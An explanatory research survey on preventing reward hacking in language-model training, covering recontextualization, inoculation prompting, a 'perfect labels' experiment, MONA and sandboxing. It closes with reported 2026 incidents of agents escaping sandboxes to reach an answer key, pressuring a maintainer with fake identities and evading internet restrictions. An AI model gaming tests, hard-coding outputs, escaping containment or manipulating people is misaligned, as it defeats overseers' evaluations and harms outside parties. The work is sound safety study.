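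If a prompt can keep a hack out of the rollouts, designers can sample with that prompt and then train the model as though it had seen a different one. Let g be the prompt used to generate rollouts and u the prompt used in the update. The estimator becomes

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (R(τᵢ) − b) ∇log π(τᵢ | u), with each τᵢ drawn from π(· | g).

The rollouts come from π(τ | g), and the update changes π(τ | u). Importance weights of π(τ | u)/π(τ | g) would correct this mismatch, but designers leave them out here on purpose because the mismatch keeps the hack's influence small.

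To see how, treat a coding task as a choice among three outcomes, each with its own score under the neutral prompt u. If b is the average reward of the sampled answers, the gradient for an outcome's score is its probability under g times its reward above that average. Suppose g warns the model not to exploit the tests:

| Outcome | Reward | Probability, neutral prompt | Probability, warning prompt | Gradient, sampled with neutral prompt | Gradient, sampled with warning |
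|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 20% | 24% | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 60% | 75% | −0.24 | −0.1875 |
| Hack | 1 | 20% | 1% | +0.12 | +0.0075 |

With ordinary training, the hack and the honest success gain equally. With the warning, the honest success gains 24 times as much as the hack does. The hack still becomes slightly more likely at first, because both kinds of rewarded answer take probability from the failures, but it falls further and further behind honest success. Importance weights would undo the warning's effect by counting each sampled hack 20 times.

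Researchers have proposed several combinations of prompts:

| Method | Prompt for sampling | Prompt for the update | Prompt in later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Semi-on-policy training | Discourages hacking | Neutral | Neutral |
| Recontextualization | Neutral or discourages hacking | More permissive than the sampling prompt | Neutral or discourages hacking |
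| Inoculation prompting | Encourages hacking | Encourages hacking | Neutral |

Recontextualization might, for example, sample answers to "Be honest" and update as though the prompt had been "Lie to the user". The model then learns to respond to requests for lies with whichever kind of answer the reward favours, whether misleadingly cheerful or honest. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that the method reduced three learned misbehaviours: pursuing a known evaluation metric at the expense of sound work, writing code for the visible test cases instead of general code, and deception. The opposite swap, encouraging misbehaviour during sampling and removing the encouragement for the update, strongly increased misbehaviour.

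Inoculation prompting, by contrast, lets the model hack. It uses the same prompt for sampling and updating, so Azarbal, who has worked on recontextualization, calls it on-policy and recontextualization off-policy. The inoculation prompts in *Shallow Beliefs* list known hacks, and one version asks the model to use them whenever it can to help test the training environments. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), such a prompt moves the triggers for bad behaviour outside normal use of the model. The paper instead proposes labelling training data with the kind of evaluation behind it, so the model can learn how weak feedback relates to the behaviour designers want. It tests this only in two small experiments.

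The evidence that inoculation prevents learned hacking is mixed. In *Steering RL Training*, some models hacked little after the researchers removed the prompt, but others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt stated that the model's only objective was to pass the tests and explained the loophole, so designers would have to know about the loophole beforehand. This prompt also reduced coding performance the most.

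In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation kept hacking below 20%, as did the other interventions tested. With inoculation, true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas penalties and cleaned fine-tuning data preserved more of the model's legitimate performance. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculated models still hacked 23% to 45% of the time on average, depending on the prompt, with margins of 10 to 17 percentage points.

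*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes another way to separate the two prompts, by training the model under a task-specific prompt and penalising changes to its answers under the default prompt. An ordinary KL penalty heavy enough to suppress hacking also prevented most of the useful learning, keeping accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. The new method suppressed hacking under the default prompt and, more surprisingly, under the training prompt, where its penalty doesn't directly apply.

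Inoculation may be better at containing a hack's wider effects. *Steering RL Training* cites Anthropic work in which inoculation kept a larger model's reward hacking from spreading into broader misbehaviour. The two results are compatible, because the Anthropic work did not examine whether the model continued to hack after training and *Steering RL Training* did not examine broader misbehaviour.

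### Hack-free answers that taught hacking

All these methods assume that what a model learns depends on more than whether its answers contain hacks. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for this assumption by deliberately swapping the prompts in the harmful direction.

The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on coding problems with visible test cases. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that input as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and 28% of its answers used special-casing. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected ones without hacks and filtered out any hacks that remained. A language model judged the answers, and a manual check caught two or three special cases the judge had missed. This left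 146 hack-free answers.

They fine-tuned the model on these answers in two ways. When the training prompt kept the encouragement to hack, the model hacked less afterwards, as expected. When they removed the encouragement, the model hacked significantly more than it had before training on new problems of exactly the same kind, even though every answer it had learned from was honest.

The reasoning before the answers offers an explanation. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. One answer considered adding a condition to satisfy a wrong expected value, then simply computed the correct minimum. Training on this answer reinforces both parts, because the log-probability of a rollout is the sum

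log π(reasoning | u) + log π(answer | reasoning, u).

Suppose a model's reasoning focuses on passing the tests in 10% of its attempts, and it hacks in 40% of those attempts and 2% of the others, or 5.8% overall. If training makes this reasoning appear in 50% of attempts but lowers the hack rate after it to 30%, the overall rate rises to 16%, even though the model hacks less often after this reasoning and no more often after other reasoning. If the reasoning had instead started at 80% of attempts and fallen to 50%, with the same changes in hack rates, the overall rate would have fallen from 32% to 16%.

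This could explain what happened when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before the training, hacked less. Every model hacked more when the researchers removed the encouragement from the training prompt than when they kept it. A model can sometimes pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, but this happens mostly when the two share a base model. That effect may have contributed to the result for GPT-4o-mini, but it can't easily account for the results in all the other models.

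One objection is that filtering changed the mix of problems. If the filter removes the problems on which hacking comes naturally, the remaining answers may show the model talking about hacking only on problems it can't easily hack. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem the model hacks 80% of the time has an 89% chance of yielding at least one honest answer. The remaining answers could still come from unusual attempts.

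The experiments did not include training on the answers without the reasoning. If hacking still rose under that training, the explanation above would be wrong or incomplete. The most dramatic-looking comparison also needs care. Hack-free training without the encouragement produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks, but the ordinary training kept the encouragement in its prompt, so it partly taught the model to follow instructions.

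The researchers confirmed the effect only in this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They also say this kind of prompt swap is almost certainly not why leading models hack rewards today. The experiment still exposes a weakness in any method that judges rollouts by their final answers, because even a perfect filter on answers can let through reasoning that makes later hacks more likely.

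It also leaves open what a model learns from semi-on-policy training. A warning against exploiting the tests might produce answers whose reasoning mentions exploits and rejects them. Training on those answers without the warning could teach the model to reject exploits, or to bring them up when nobody has asked. The perfect-labels experiment doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because the researchers didn't compare reasoning that explicitly rejected a hack with reasoning that merely mentioned the tests.

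### Hacks that take several steps

Some hacks depend on an early action that pays off only later. A model that writes its own tests before writing a program can write tests that nearly any program would pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by changing which rewards can reinforce an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step t with

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

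whereas MONA credits it with

rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ).

The approval comes from an overseer who judges whether the action looks like a good step towards the goal. The overseer can think far ahead, but the learner optimises only the immediate result.

Suppose trivial tests lead to a final reward of 10, and thorough ones lead to 4 because the program sometimes fails them. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, an overseer who sees only the tests might rate the trivial ones 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.9, so training favours the thorough ones. The overseer needs to know only that the trivial tests are poor, not that they are part of a hack.

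Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA prevented multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced in two language-model tasks and a gridworld. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that take hundreds. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. For example, the model could write thorough tests and then hard-code the expected outputs when it writes the program. MONA can also perform worse than ordinary training, because the learner gets no credit for a plan that works if it looked pointless to the overseer. The overseer must judge each action without waiting for its results, because if approval depended on the final score, the later reward would reinforce the early action through the approval.

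### Motives instead of actions

Some safety researchers conclude from results like these that designers should focus on shaping a model's motives. A motive here is an internal tendency that affects behaviour across many situations, and doesn't imply feelings. One model might write a correct program because the user asked for one, and another because it expects a test to score the program. Their programs can be identical, in which case both receive the same reward despite their different motives.

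The argument is that when two motives lead to equally high rewards, designers are free to encourage the better one, because doing so gives up no reward and so training isn't pushed to undo the choice. Training does keep pushing towards a high-scoring action that designers block, as it did when the filter capped the delivery robot's speed. Choosing between motives also improves behaviour in new situations, where the reward no longer applies, more than blocking an action does.

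The premise holds only while the motives earn the same reward. In an environment with a loophole, a model that looks for whatever raises its score will find the loophole more often than one that tries to help the user. The reward then favours the worse motive, which brings back the pressure the argument was meant to avoid.

It is also unclear how precisely training acts on motives. Alex Turner, who mentored the perfect-labels project, argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and counts the result as a success for this view. A reply in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* argues that when written reasoning leads to a reward, the update clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but it need not reinforce the computation that originally produced the text. The gradient points towards whatever change inside the network most easily makes the same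 text more likely. The experiment supports the claim about written reasoning, but an argument about motives also requires that reward reinforce the internal computations that led to it.

No existing experiment cleanly separates motives from actions. Changing a prompt changes both what the model does and why it might be doing it. The perfect-labels experiment comes close by keeping the final answers honest, but the model also samples its written reasoning, and training reinforces that too. More direct attempts to change a model's outlook have had limited success. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents, a technique for changing what a model believes, did not protect it against the broader misbehaviour that can follow from learning to hack. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately avoid trying some behaviours during training so that the reward could not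 change them.

### The sandbox as a safe region

Prompts only change how likely a hack is. To make some hacks impossible, designers run language-model agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to files, programs and the internet. The sandbox serves the same purpose as a robot's safe region.

A well-designed sandbox also protects the scoring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose submitted changes ran in a separate environment for grading, so the agent couldn't alter the grader by changing its own workspace. The developers also removed later project history and other files that might reveal the reference solution. These measures block hacks outside the intended region. The developers used a second model as a judge for hacks inside it, such as a program that exploits a gap in the tests, and gave successful hacks no reward.

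The proofs behind the hard limits for robots depended on a model of the robot's surroundings. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent can do with a computer, so designers may not know where the sandbox's boundary lies. If something outside the sandbox would raise the score, training or testing rewards the agent for finding a way out. Even rare escapes become likely over enough rollouts. If one rollout in a million escaped, a project with 19.3 million rollouts, the number Deng and colleagues collected, would have about 19 escapes on average.

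In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, the agents were trying to retrieve the benchmark's answer key. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and concluded in findings published in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked. If METR is right, moving the answer key out of reach would not have removed the incentive to break in. Wong and colleagues also mention an agent based on an Anthropic model that used fake identities to pressure an outside software maintainer during another evaluation.

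OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Deng and colleagues cite Anthropic's post for reports that loopholes had begun to appear faster than people could filter or fix them.

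The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.
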